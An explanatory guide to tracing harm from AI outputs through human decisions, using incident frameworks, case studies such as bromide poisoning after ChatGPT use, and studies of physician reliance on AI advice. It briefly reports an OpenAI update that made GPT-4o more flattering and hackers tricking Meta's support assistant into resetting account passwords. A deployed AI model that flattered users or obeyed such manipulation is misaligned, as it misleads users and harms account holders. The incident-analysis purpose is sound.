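# Tracing harm from an AI system's output through human action: how to build, test and use the causal chain

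## What it means to trace harm from an AI output through a human decision

Many AI systems cause harm only because someone acts on their output. A school's software flags an essay as copied, or a recruiter's software puts an application at the bottom of a list, and a person then decides how to respond. Tracing such harm means reconstructing the path from the output, through the person's action, to the injury or loss, and asking at each step what would have happened otherwise.

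Suppose software reads a chest scan and returns "no abnormality", although the patient has a blood clot in his lung. The doctor sees that reading and withholds the blood-thinning drug she would have given for a clot. Over the next two days the patient gets worse. This chain has three nodes: an output (the reading), a human action (withholding the drug) and a harm (the patient's decline). Two causal links join them. The first link, from output to action, is that the doctor withheld the drug because of the reading. The second link, from action to harm, is that the patient declined because he did not get the drug. Either claim can be false even if all these events happened in this order.

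An output is whatever the system presents to a person, such as a score, a ranking, an alert, a recommendation or a text. The absence of an alert that should have appeared also counts. Human action includes prescribing a drug, rejecting an applicant and not looking any further. Harm is a loss to an identifiable person or group that one can describe and, where possible, measure. A wrong reading is an error, but it does not by itself harm the patient.

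The International Medical Device Regulators Forum's *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025) suggests a broader definition of harm that includes "reduction of effectiveness". Under this definition, bias in a decision-making system would count as harm even if no patient suffered. This makes sense for a regulator who wants to catch faults early, but it is unhelpful for tracing because it merges the first node with the third and leaves nothing to trace.

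Suppose the doctor looks at the images herself, spots the clot and gives the drug. The output is just as wrong, but there is no harm. The AI Incident Database, a public archive of reported harms and near harms, applies the same principle. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors that a chatbot's incorrect answer is usually just a product error if nobody relies on it.

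Suppose the patient does get worse, but he had a brain haemorrhage last month, and the doctor would have withheld a blood thinner whatever the software returned. Then the first link fails. Or suppose she did rely on the reading, but the clot was so far advanced that the drug would not have helped. Then the second link fails. Both versions have the same timeline as the original case (wrong reading, no drug, decline), so telling the three apart requires evidence about what the doctor would have done with a correct reading and how the patient would have fared on the drug.

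The but-for test is a way to check whether a harm would have occurred without its supposed cause. It needs a baseline, meaning a situation to compare with the actual one, because "without the wrong reading" could mean with a correct reading or with no software at all. Suppose the software misses a clot on a scan, and the clot is so faint that the radiologist on duty, working alone, would have missed it too. The software's output made a difference to the patient compared with a correct reading, but not compared with the radiologist alone. Both answers are right. The first bears on how good the software is, and the second on whether the hospital harmed its patients by buying it.

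### Accident investigation and device safety

People laid out harms as sequences of events long before AI. Accident investigators reconstruct crashes second by second, and safety engineers turned the same reasoning into methods they could use before anything goes wrong. *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971*, from the British standards body BSI, lists fault tree analysis, which works backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could produce it, and failure mode and effects analysis, which works forwards from each part that might fail. The US military's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882, is part of the same history.

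This came to medical devices through ISO 14971, the international standard for managing their risks. The standard distinguishes a hazard from a hazardous situation, which is a circumstance that exposes people, property or the environment to one or more hazards (Outsourced Pharma, 2021). A "foreseeable sequence of events" leads to that situation. The scheme is easy to apply to a frayed cable, where the hazard is the current and the sequence ends with a nurse touching the bare wire.

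Software that only informs people is a harder case, because a wrong reading does not injure anyone directly. The Johner Institute, a consultancy, treats incorrect information as one link in a chain of causes that can lead to a hazard. IMDRF will call the information itself a hazard when it is delayed, inappropriate or erroneous. Under either label, something has to happen between the information and the injury, and very often it is a person's decision. IMDRF therefore suggests asking whether an erroneous output would "put the patient on a path toward subsequent harm".

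IMDRF's worked example is software that searches health records for signs of prediabetes, the stage before diabetes. IMDRF rates the risk of harm through a doctor's decision as low, because doctors have time to review the output and have other data that could reveal the condition. It also notes that some patients could come to harm much later because the software never flagged their cases for review. In those cases, doctors have no output to question.

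### The CSET framework

The version of the model built for AI comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. Its AI Harm Framework grew out of a year spent annotating about 100 cases from the AI Incident Database. Hoffmann and Frase (2023), in *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, require four elements before they will speak of an AI harm:

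1. an entity that experienced
2. a harm event or a harm issue, which
3. one can link directly to a consequence of the behaviour of
4. an AI system.

The entity may be a person, a place or a thing. A harm event is harm that definitely occurred, while a harm issue is harm that did not occur but reasonably could have, including near misses. The framework leaves each user to define "AI system". When CSET applied its own definition to the database, it excluded a formula for estimating kidney function that underestimated the risk to Black patients, because it did not consider the formula AI. The harm was real, and a chain from output to human action to harm would still describe it.

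The third element is the most important. Hoffmann and Frase require "a clear chain of events" from the AI to the harm. The AI need not be the sole cause, but the harm must be one that would not have occurred if the system had been absent or had behaved differently. This but-for test has two baselines, and the faint clot passes on one and fails on the other, so anyone applying the framework has to choose between them. In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, Hoffmann (2025) later named the sequence the "chain of harm" and described it as a central component of the framework. The form for CSET's annotators at the AI Incident Database allows "Maybe" where the link is unclear.

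In 2017 a driverless metro train in Delhi ran into a wall because staff had failed to apply the brakes after a maintenance check. The train used AI, but Hoffmann and Frase do not count the crash as an AI harm. It does not meet the link requirement, because nothing the AI did connects the system to the damage. An unbraked train without AI would presumably have hit the same wall.

They do count the death of a pedestrian struck by an Uber self-driving test car in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. Their reason is that the car's AI model had trouble classifying jaywalkers as pedestrians and so recognised her late. According to *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, but never classified her correctly or predicted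 her path. By design, it did not brake in an emergency to soften a collision, and left that to the operator in the driver's seat. The operator was looking down towards her phone and looked up about one second before impact.

The NTSB nonetheless identified the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system. It listed Uber's weak safety procedures as a contributing factor, and named the pedestrian's impairment and Arizona's lax oversight of testing as further factors. The same causal chain can support both this finding and CSET's, because Hoffmann and Frase ask whether the AI's behaviour was necessary for the death, while the NTSB picks out the failure it considers most important and ranks the others below it. Showing that the AI was in the chain therefore doesn't by itself settle who is to blame.

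The Uber case also fits the three-node model awkwardly, because the car was driving itself and the operator's part was to catch its mistakes, not to act on a reading or a recommendation. Hoffmann describes a closer match from the United Kingdom, where immigrants could prove their English by passing a test run by the company ETS. To catch people sitting the test for others, ETS used voice recognition software, which flagged 97% of the recordings as suspicious over three years. Two members of staff had to agree before a result counted as invalid. Staff classified more than half of the flagged tests as invalid, and the government cancelled visas and began deportations.

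This chain has two human actions, the reviewers' and then the officials'. Hoffmann thinks automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking, probably influenced the reviewers. That is plausible given the 97%, but it is still an inference, and it is unclear whether the reviewers had any training in comparing voices. A proper test of the first link would need to show how many of the same recordings they would have rejected without a flag.

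The framework also sorts harms into tangible and intangible. Tangible harm is material, such as a broken arm, a lost income or a wrecked car, so a third party can observe it and verify it afterwards. Intangible harm, such as psychological harm, discrimination or damage to a reputation, is not directly observable, though its consequences may be. Hoffmann and Frase cite a system that produced both, the Dutch tax authority's fraud prediction system, which wrongly accused thousands of families of cheating on child care benefits. Families lost payments and fell into debt, which are tangible harms. The model also treated a second nationality as a sign of high risk, and this unequal treatment is an intangible harm.

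The distinction matters because CSET's annotators disagreed more often about whether an intangible harm had happened at all, and a causal link is hard to test when two careful people cannot agree that the harm at the end of it occurred. The annotators debated, for instance, the case of a Scottish football club's automatic camera that kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball. The distinction does not rank harms by severity. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* bases ten of its thirteen harm categories on CSET's and adds three, including psychological harm.

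### "Directly or indirectly"

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, defines AI incidents more broadly. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. The harms are injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of certain legal protections, and harm to property, communities or the environment. This definition contains no explicit but-for test. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is an AI hazard.

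CSET and the OECD use the word "direct" differently. For CSET, a link is direct if there is a clear chain and the harm depended on the AI, even if a human decision comes in between. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, an OECD paper by Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), classifies a physician's acceptance of a wrong treatment suggestion from an AI tool as indirect, under overreliance, but a fraud detector's failure to catch suspicious transactions as direct, under failure to act. The scan case would fit both categories, which the framework allows, since the software missed a clot it was there to find and the doctor accepted the result. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024) acknowledges that separating direct from indirect impacts is harder than it first looks. It seems better to ask which links in the chain hold than whether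 they are direct.

Atherton and McGregor offer the most usable wording for this test. They ask whether, without the system's action, output, omission or delegated authority, the specific harm would "probably have occurred in substantially the same way". "Probably" is needed because nobody can rerun the event. "Substantially the same way" is needed for cases such as a patient who would have declined anyway, but a month later or less severely.

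### The order of work

The first step is to set out the chain, which is easiest to do starting from the harm: who lost what, compared with which baseline, after whose action, and what output that person had seen. This step excludes some harms. Hoffmann leaves aside the effects of AI companions on human relationships, for example, because they rarely appear as separate incidents, and a single chain describes them badly.

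The next step is to test each link separately, because the two links need different kinds of evidence. The first link concerns a person's decision, so the evidence is about what the doctor saw, when she saw it, and what she or doctors like her decide without the output. The second concerns the effect of her action, so the evidence in this case is about clots and drugs. If either link fails, the output did not cause the harm along that path, however bad the output was.

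If both hold, other causes still need weighing, as they did in Tempe. The but-for test can fail when two causes were each enough to produce the harm, which is one reason philosophers and computer scientists have developed more formal definitions of causation. Courts also apply further tests before they hold anyone liable.

The last task, estimating risk, follows the same chain forwards, before anyone has been harmed. ISO 14971 defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. For the scan software, the probability depends on how often it misses a clot, how often a doctor who sees "no abnormality" then withholds the drug, and how often a patient with an untreated clot gets worse.

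## Setting out the chain: the harm, the comparison, the person who acted and the output

The investigator begins a trace by writing down the chain in five entries, in this order: the harm, the baseline, the act that caused the harm and the person who performed it, the output that person saw, and any rival chains that would explain the same harm. The harm comes first because an investigator who starts from a shocking output can easily assume that it harmed someone.

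*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a medical case report, is a good practice case because there is excellent evidence for one half of the chain and little for the other. A 60-year-old man came to an emergency department worried that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had poisoned himself by replacing table salt (sodium chloride) with sodium bromide for three months. He had bought the sodium bromide online after consulting ChatGPT.

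### Where to start, and how finely to divide the chain

Working backwards from a harm starts with something that definitely happened to somebody, but people can only start from harms they have noticed. An applicant whose file no recruiter opened has no reason to report anything, and her case will probably not be in the public incident databases, which depend on news coverage.

Working forwards means starting from what a system can do and asking who might act on it. This can uncover harms that nobody has complained about, and it is the only option before deployment. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, as Hoffmann describes it, requires developers to specify the pathways through which a systemic risk from their model might materialise. But there are far too many possible pathways, and most of them never lead to harm. After an incident, it makes sense to work back from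 the harm to the output, then forward to everyone else who received the same output, because some of them may have suffered the same harm without knowing where it came from.

The three-node chain is often too coarse. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) mentions two self-driving accidents that involved the same vehicle and similar harm. One arose from unexpected braking and the other from a misidentified stop sign. A record that contains only "collision, injury" would not distinguish them, although they need different fixes. But a chain divided too finely is harder to support, because every extra link needs its own evidence.

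A workable rule is to split a link wherever another person could have acted differently or the kind of evidence changes. In the bromide case, this separates reading the answer, ordering the powder and eating it. An order leaves a receipt and eating bromide leaves a trace in the blood, but the man's doctors had no record of the answer he read.

### The harm and the baseline

The harm entry needs to state who was harmed, what happened, when it began and how it was measured. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) labelled 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases using a written codebook, and several of its rules are worth copying. Coders record only harm that has occurred. They date it from when it began rather than from the first news report or lawsuit, so they date a wrongful arrest after a false face match from the arrest itself. They support every label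 with a word-for-word quote from the source, and enter "unknown" if there isn't one.

Under the codebook, harm alleged in a lawsuit also counts as reported harm. That is reasonable for counting incidents, but a trace should mark it as an allegation. The victim does not have to be named yet. On the AI Incident Database's annotation form, annotators record only whether a specific person or other entity could theoretically be identified.

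The measurements for the bromide patient are unusually good. His first blood test gave a chloride level of 126 mmol/L, where the normal range is 98 to 108. His anion gap, a check on the balance of charged particles in the blood, was −21 (sodium minus chloride minus bicarbonate, or 141 − 126 − 36). A gap that far below zero suggested that the chloride reading was false. The hospital's chloride sensor also reacts to high levels of bromide, and a dedicated test eventually found 1,700 mg of bromide per litre, over 230 times the upper end of the normal range. Within a day of admission he was hallucinating and tried to escape, and he spent three weeks in hospital. It is less clear when the harm began, because his acne, fatigue and insomnia are described only as "recently" noticed.

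Investigators should choose the baseline next, before they examine the links, because later it is tempting to pick whichever comparison gives the preferred answer. As with the faint clot, the choice depends on whether the question is about the system or the decision to deploy it. Comparing the outcome with what would have happened without a system is often practical, because the organisation still has records of its earlier procedure.

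In the bromide case, the "no system" comparison has to include what the man would have done without ChatGPT. He had read about the harms of table salt, found only advice on cutting sodium, and decided to cut out chloride as a personal experiment. *A Case of Bromism* compares ChatGPT with a medical expert, who would have been very unlikely to suggest sodium bromide. That is surely true, but there is no sign that he would have asked one. A web search seems a more realistic alternative, and it is much less clear that a search would have stopped him from taking bromide. Another possible baseline is the same answer with a warning against eating bromide, which is the most useful comparison for judging the chatbot's design.

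### The act and the person who performed it

The investigator starts from the harm, looks for the last thing a person did or failed to do that led to it, and works back until reaching someone who had seen the output. Where several people acted, as the ETS reviewers and then the immigration officials did, the investigator records what each person saw on a separate line.

The organisation that ran the system needs its own entry too. In April 2026, hackers tricked Meta's AI support assistant into resetting the passwords of Instagram accounts. Allmendinger and colleagues report that the AI Incident Database lists both Meta and the hackers as deployers. Their own codebook assigns that role only to Meta, because Meta ran the assistant and the hackers exploited it.

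It also matters whether anyone was in a position to stop the system. The codebook uses four levels of action autonomy, which come from an OECD classification of AI systems:

| Level | The system's act | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human out of the loop | took effect with nobody reviewing it or able to stop it | a platform automatically suspends every account above a set score |
| Human on the loop | was the system's own, while a person monitored it and could intervene | the Uber test car in Tempe |
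| Human in the loop | had no effect until a person approved it or acted on it, one case at a time | the ETS staff who reviewed flagged recordings |
| Human support | was really a person's act, with the system as a tool | someone forges a photograph with an image generator |

To choose a level, coders first identify what the system did that led to the harm, then check whether anyone came between that step and the victims. The person harmed never counts as the human in the loop. An organisation is in the loop only if a person reviews each case, so a firm that automatically rejects every applicant below a threshold is out of the loop, even if it employs recruiters. A company's collection of training data counts as human support, but if the trained system's output causes the harm, coders classify that output instead.

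Under this last rule, the bromide case falls most naturally under "human out of the loop", because nobody reviewed ChatGPT's answer before it reached the man, who was also the person harmed. This is so even though the whole chain runs through his decision to eat the powder. The rule makes sense if the aim is to show whether anyone stood between the system and the people it affected, but it means the autonomy level can't replace the entry for who acted.

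"On the loop" also needs care because it assumes that the person monitoring could have intervened. Hoffmann cites an investigation by the US road safety regulator that found many crashes in which the driver-assistance system handed control to the driver less than one second before impact. The record should therefore include how long the person had to intervene.

How reliably can people assign these labels? In *Whose Risks Count?* two language models did the coding, Claude Opus 5.5 on every incident and the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5 on a 10% sample. The study measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when coders agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict. On 100 incidents Opus reached 0.92 against a human coder across the labels. Over three runs, agreement between the two models was:

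- 0.88–0.90 on the type of risk
- 0.86–0.92 on the provider, the organisation that developed the system or sold it under its own name
- 0.76–0.83 on who suffered the harm
- 0.73–0.80 on where the harm arose (in the system, in people's use of it or in wider society)
- 0.66–0.84 on the deployer

The deployer has both the lowest figure and the widest range. This is a problem for tracing, because the person who acted often works for the deployer. The study gives no separate figure for action autonomy.

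Other work suggests that four levels may be hard to tell apart. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) reached a kappa of 0.95 on autonomy across a sample of its 695 incidents, but it used only two levels, low and high, because incident reports rarely document finer detail consistently. In *Defining and Categorising Human-AI Interactions in Clinical Trials* (2026), agreement on whether a trial had a human on the loop averaged 4.1 out of 8, compared with 7.6 on whether the AI served as a tool. It is safer to record who saw the output, who could have stopped it and how quickly, and to treat the level as a summary of those facts.

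### The output, including silence

The output entry should contain what was on the screen, word for word or as an image. A paraphrase is risky because small differences in wording can change the diagnosis. A patient's recollection that ChatGPT had suggested bromide would fit both "Bromide can replace chloride in some cleaning products" and "try bromide instead of salt".

Silence is harder to record. One reason to treat it as an output is that people often take the absence of an alert as reassurance and do nothing. But a system is silent about almost everything, so without some limit every harm would have an AI's silence somewhere in its causal chain. A sensible limit is to count silence only if the system's task included alerting people to this kind of problem and someone was there to receive the alert. The record then needs to state what alert should have appeared, when it should have appeared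 and who would have seen it.

It also needs proof that the system was running. A nurse who saw no alert can't tell whether the risk score was just below the alert threshold, the server was down, or the alert was on a screen nobody opened. Each indicates a different fault, and investigators can tell them apart only from the logs.

An output can also matter because of what it leaves out. When the doctors in the bromide case put their own question to ChatGPT 3.5, the reply mentioned bromide and included a note that context matters, but it contained no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. If the man got a similar answer, the missing warning may have mattered more than anything in the text.

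### What to preserve

Ezell and colleagues set out what investigators need after incidents with AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by themselves. Most of it applies to chatbots and scoring tools too:

- the full exchange, with the user's prompts, the system's outputs and any outside material it drew on, such as web pages
- the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and any written reasoning the model produced
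- the exact version of the model and the system, settings such as the random seed, and a log of recent changes
- timestamps and session identifiers that tie these records together
- for systems that use tools, such as a browser, what the tools did and what they returned

The version matters because a product can change while keeping the same name. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o noticeably more flattering. The next month, a change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Anyone who tested either product a few weeks later could have got quite different answers.

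A trace through a human decision also needs to include the interface as the person saw it: where the output appeared, how prominent it was, and whether she had to click to see the details. System logs may record that an alert went out but not that it sat in a closed tab. The trace also needs a record of her judgement from before the output appeared, such as a draft report, an order or a note. Without such a record, it is hard to measure how much she relied on the output. Asking her months later is a poor substitute, because by then she knows how the case ended.

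Speed matters because many of these records are temporary. Ezell and colleagues note that Anthropic keeps inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that Anthropic and OpenAI let approved customers arrange for no storage. In Allmendinger and colleagues' data, among incidents where both dates are known, the date listed in the database is a median of 117 days after the harm began. By then, a 30-day log will have been deleted unless someone has asked the company to keep it. Ezell and colleagues recommend that companies extend storage when an investigation needs it, and that they keep logs longer by default in riskier settings, such as financial decisions.

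### Rival chains

A rival chain is another route to the same harm. Investigators tend to stop looking once they have one plausible story, so it helps to have a list of prompts. Hoffmann provides a good one. She studied more than 200 incidents and found six mechanisms of harm, which can serve as questions:

- **Harm by design:** did the developer build the system to do this?
- **AI misuse:** did a user turn the system to harmful ends against the developer's intentions?
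- **Attacks on AI systems:** did someone tamper with the system or manipulate its inputs?
- **AI failures:** did the system make an error, malfunction, get worse over time or produce biased output?
- **Failures of human oversight:** did a person who should have caught the problem miss it, or feel unable to overrule the system?
- **Integration harm:** did the system work as intended in a setting where it did not fit?

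When Hoffmann applied these to a random sample of 200 incidents, she linked 89 to AI failures, far more than to any other mechanism. AI failure is therefore a natural first guess, but the count is weak evidence about any particular case because the database over-represents cases that attract journalists. In another 48 incidents, she could not tell whether the harm came from the system's design or from misuse, because too little was known about the system.

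Several mechanisms can operate at once, so a second "yes" does not always mean there is a rival. A missed clot and a doctor who failed to check the scan belong to the same chain. A rival must be able to produce the harm without the output, or by a different route from it. NarxCare, for example, gives doctors a score for a patient's risk of opioid misuse. Patients in pain have struggled to get their medicines, and the obvious chain is that doctors believed high scores. But many US states require doctors to consult the programme, in some states police can see the data without a warrant, and doctors fear for their licences. Some might have refused the same prescriptions because of the surveillance, even without a score.

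One rival explanation should always involve no AI. CSET's *Understanding AI Harms* gives the example of a child who dials a random number and runs up an expensive phone bill. The phone may contain an AI assistant, but the assistant had nothing to do with the call.

In the bromide case, ChatGPT's part in the harm depends on what the man asked. If he asked what he could eat instead of salt and ChatGPT answered bromide, this was an AI failure. If he asked only a chemistry question and got an accurate answer about cleaning, it looks more like integration harm. Neither version is misuse in Hoffmann's sense, which requires malicious intent.

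Other possible explanations don't involve ChatGPT. The man was already searching for a way to avoid chloride, so he could have come across bromide elsewhere. His illness may also have had other causes, since he had an extremely restrictive diet and lacked vitamin C, folate and vitamin B12, and a shortage of B12 can cause psychiatric symptoms on its own. These deficiencies may have contributed, but they do not explain the bromide in his blood. His psychosis improved while he was taking an antipsychotic drug, which alone would prove little about the cause, but he left hospital off the drug and was still well two weeks later.

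### The completed record sheet

Most entries on a record sheet will be uncertain, so each needs a status showing how certain it is. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (2022) uses a simple scheme that marks every label as known or potential. Across its first 41 incidents, 51% of labels were only potential. Causes seem harder to agree on than harms. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), an analysis of 1,331 incidents involving children, coders reached acceptable agreement on the category of harm but only moderate agreement on how the system had failed.

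The OECD framework by Perset and colleagues is a longer ready-made form, with 29 criteria of which seven are mandatory. It suits reporting to governments, but it leaves room for additional guidelines on causes. For a trace, a shorter sheet that shows what each entry rests on is more useful. For the bromide case it would look like this:

| Entry | Bromide case | Rests on | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
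| Harm | bromide poisoning with psychosis; three weeks in hospital | blood tests, clinical observation | known |
| Start of harm | some time during the three months on bromide | patient's account | potential |
| Baseline | a web search; or the same answer with a warning | investigator's choice | – |
| Act and actor | patient ate sodium bromide in place of salt | patient's account, bromide level | known |
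| Prior judgement | had decided to cut out chloride | patient's account | potential |
| Output | a text in which bromide could replace chloride | patient's memory, doctors' own query | potential |
| Version | ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0 | doctors' inference from the timeline | potential |
| Autonomy level | human out of the loop | codebook rule on the person harmed | potential |
| Rival for first link | found bromide by another route | his existing search for a substitute | open |
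| Rival for second link | vitamin deficiency caused the psychosis | blood tests; recovery counts against it | unlikely as sole cause |

The second link, from eating bromide to the illness, is about as well supported as a single case allows. The doctors had to reconstruct the first link because they had no access to the conversation, and *A Case of Bromism* states that they will never know for certain what the output was. When they queried ChatGPT 3.5 themselves, it mentioned bromide without a health warning, but the man may have received a different answer because replies depend on what the user has typed before. His own account is also ambiguous, since the report adds that the swap he read about was "likely for other purposes, such as cleaning".

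Press coverage left out much of this uncertainty. Gulf News' *60-year-old follows ChatGPT salt diet tips, ends up hospitalised for 3 weeks* stated as fact that the AI had recommended sodium bromide. When Live Science sought comment from OpenAI for *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*, a spokesperson pointed to terms of use under which people should not rely on ChatGPT's output as their sole source of information. Those terms may matter for deciding who is responsible, but they don't show what the man read. Someone would need the conversation itself to establish that, and he is the obvious person to ask for it.

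## Testing whether the output changed what the person did

Even if the missing ChatGPT conversation were found, it would show only what the man read. The first link also requires that he would have acted differently with another output, or with none. People often follow advice to do something they were going to do anyway.

### Why agreement does not show influence

A simulation in Spain gives an idea of how much agreement is coincidence. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had 13 family doctors hold 260 voice consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to every consultation and suggested diagnoses, but the doctors saw its suggestions in only 140 consultations, chosen at random.

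The assistant's main suggestion was wrong in 51 of the consultations where doctors could see it, and the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 29 of those (57%). When the wrong suggestion was hidden, doctors still matched it in 19 of 47 consultations (40%), presumably because some cases mislead both doctors and software. At that rate, about 21 of the 29 matches would have happened anyway, and about eight are attributable to seeing the suggestion. Someone reviewing only those 29 files could easily attribute all of them to the AI.

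Even those eight are uncertain, because the adjusted difference was 17 percentage points with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) from −2.7 to 36.8. One of the three authors is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

Figures from courtrooms raise the same problem. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a risk score that some US judges see when they decide whether to release a defendant before trial. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, reports that judges who saw the PSA's recommendations followed them 70% of the time. It also cites a laboratory study in which participants changed their predictions in 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. The tasks and people differ, and the figures also measure different things. The 70% includes cases in which the judge would have made the same decision without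 the score, while the 7% includes only changed predictions.

Researchers still use agreement widely. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how people rely on AI advice, and eight of them reported the share of decisions that agreed with the AI. Another common measure is the switch fraction, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines as the share of initial disagreements in which the person moves to the system's answer. This captures change, but it counts a doctor who corrects her mistake the same as one who abandons a correct diagnosis. Asking people how much they trust the system is no substitute for measuring what they do, because people may have to use a system they distrust.

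### Three designs that do

In the simplest design, a person commits to an answer, sees the output and can then revise the answer. This catches individual changes of mind, and 20 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review used some version of it. But people also change their answers simply because someone has asked them to look again. A comparison group that gets a second look without any output would control for this, but many studies don't have one.

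Researchers can also randomise access to the output, as the Spanish simulation did. This works in real institutions too. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes a trial in which judges received the PSA's scores and recommendation for a random selection of cases. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) uses the trial's data to compare the PSA's recommendations with the decisions of judges who saw them and of judges who did not, a comparison that the 70% figure alone does not provide.

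Randomising who has access to the system measures the average effect of having it, but can hide changes that cancel out. If a tool corrects ten doctors and misleads ten others, doctors with the tool will be as accurate on average as doctors without it.

The remaining design gives everyone the system and randomises whether its advice is correct. This isolates the effect of an error, because nothing else differs systematically between the groups. Researchers can do this only with fictional cases, since deliberately leaving a clot out of a real patient's report would be unethical.

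Choosing between randomising access and planting errors also means choosing a baseline. Randomised access compares the output with no system, while planted errors compare a wrong output with a correct one, so the two would lead to opposite conclusions about the faint clot.

### Adopting correct advice and resisting incorrect advice

Once there is a judgement from before the output, it is possible to separate useful reliance from harmful reliance. Schemmer and colleagues proposed two rates for this in 2023:

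- **Rate of adopting correct advice** (relative AI reliance, or RAIR) = decisions in which the person was first wrong, received correct advice and switched to it ÷ all decisions in which the person was first wrong and the advice was correct
- **Rate of resisting incorrect advice** (relative self-reliance, or RSR) = decisions in which the person was first right, received incorrect advice and kept the right answer ÷ all decisions in which the person was first right and the advice was incorrect

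Someone who always follows the output scores 100% on the first rate and 0% on the second, and someone who always ignores it scores the reverse. Someone who tosses a coin at every disagreement scores about 50% on both. The two rates add up to about 100% in all three cases, so a higher total suggests that people can tell good advice from bad.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) used these rates in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, a study of 46 physicians working in dermatology. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for a total of 736 decisions. After answering each question, the physician saw the answer from CORA, an AI assistant that cites medical texts, and judged whether each cited passage supported that answer. The physician could then change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, with 110 corrections and 23 harmful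 reversals (right answers changed to wrong ones).

The published counts are enough to reconstruct where all the changes came from:

| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Right at the end | Wrong at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 473 | 467 | 6 |
| right | wrong | 48 | 31 | 17 |
| wrong | right | 171 | 110 | 61 |
| wrong | wrong | 44 | 0 | 44 |

The physicians adopted correct advice in 110 of 171 cases (64.3%) and resisted incorrect advice in 31 of 48 (64.6%). These rates add up to about 129%, above the 100% expected if they had followed correct and incorrect advice equally often, so they had some ability to tell when CORA was wrong. They still gave up a correct answer in more than a third of the cases where CORA wrongly contradicted them. The resistance rate is a rough estimate because it is based on only 48 cases, and its confidence interval runs from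 51% to 78%.

The table also shows why average accuracy is a poor guide to harm. CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%, so physicians would have beaten their actual score of 82.6% by copying it every time. But they would also have got all 48 questions in the second row wrong. If these had been patients, copying CORA every time would have been better on average but worse for 48 identifiable people whose doctors had been right, and somebody tracing a harm usually starts from one of those people.

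#### When a citation seems to support the wrong answer

Physicians were much more likely to adopt CORA's answer when they thought that at least one citation supported it. When CORA was right and they were wrong, they switched in 93 of 121 cases with apparent support (76.9%) and in 17 of 50 without it (34.0%). When CORA was wrong and they were right, they abandoned their answer in 15 of 23 cases with apparent support (65.2%) and in 2 of 25 without it (8.0%).

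The study did not assign good and bad citations at random, so this result does not prove that citations mislead doctors. The physicians rated the citations after seeing CORA's answer, and a physician who was already starting to accept that answer may have judged the passage more generously. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that this part of their evidence is observational, and they suggest an experiment that would pair right and wrong answers with supporting, merely relevant and contradictory passages.

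*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) varied whether AI advice came with a written explanation. Participants overrode incorrect advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% of cases with them, which is not a measurable difference. The effect of explanations on whether people followed advice also did not differ detectably between correct and incorrect advice, so there is little sign that explanations helped people spot errors.

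#### The other six reversals

Only 17 of the 23 harmful reversals happened when CORA was wrong. By subtraction, the other six were among the 473 decisions in which the physician and CORA both had the right answer. In those six, the physician then changed to a wrong answer. The two rates leave these cases out because they cover only disagreements. Raees and Papangelis list this as one of eight possible combinations and show that it has no label in Schemmer and colleagues' scheme. Another scheme calls it "detrimental under-reliance" because the person ends up rejecting correct advice.

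Chanda and colleagues do not explain the six. Some may be misclicks or ordinary second thoughts. In others, a physician may have read a passage CORA cited and thought it favoured another option, in which case the output contributed to the error even though its answer was correct.

The six also provide a rough check on the 17. Physicians abandoned 1.3% of their correct answers when CORA agreed with them and 35% when it wrongly disagreed. If they would have abandoned 1.3% without CORA's influence, that would account for less than one of the 17. The rate without CORA's influence is probably higher than 1.3%, because agreement is reassuring and because the 48 questions that CORA got wrong may have been harder. But it would have to be far higher to explain most of the 17.

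A draft report can supply the same kind of evidence in a real case. If the scan doctor's draft said "clot" and she deleted it after seeing the software's "no abnormality" result, the change is hard to explain without the software. Without a draft, the evidence shows only that her conclusion matched the software's, and in the Spanish simulation most such matches would have occurred without the software.

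### What planted errors do to doctors

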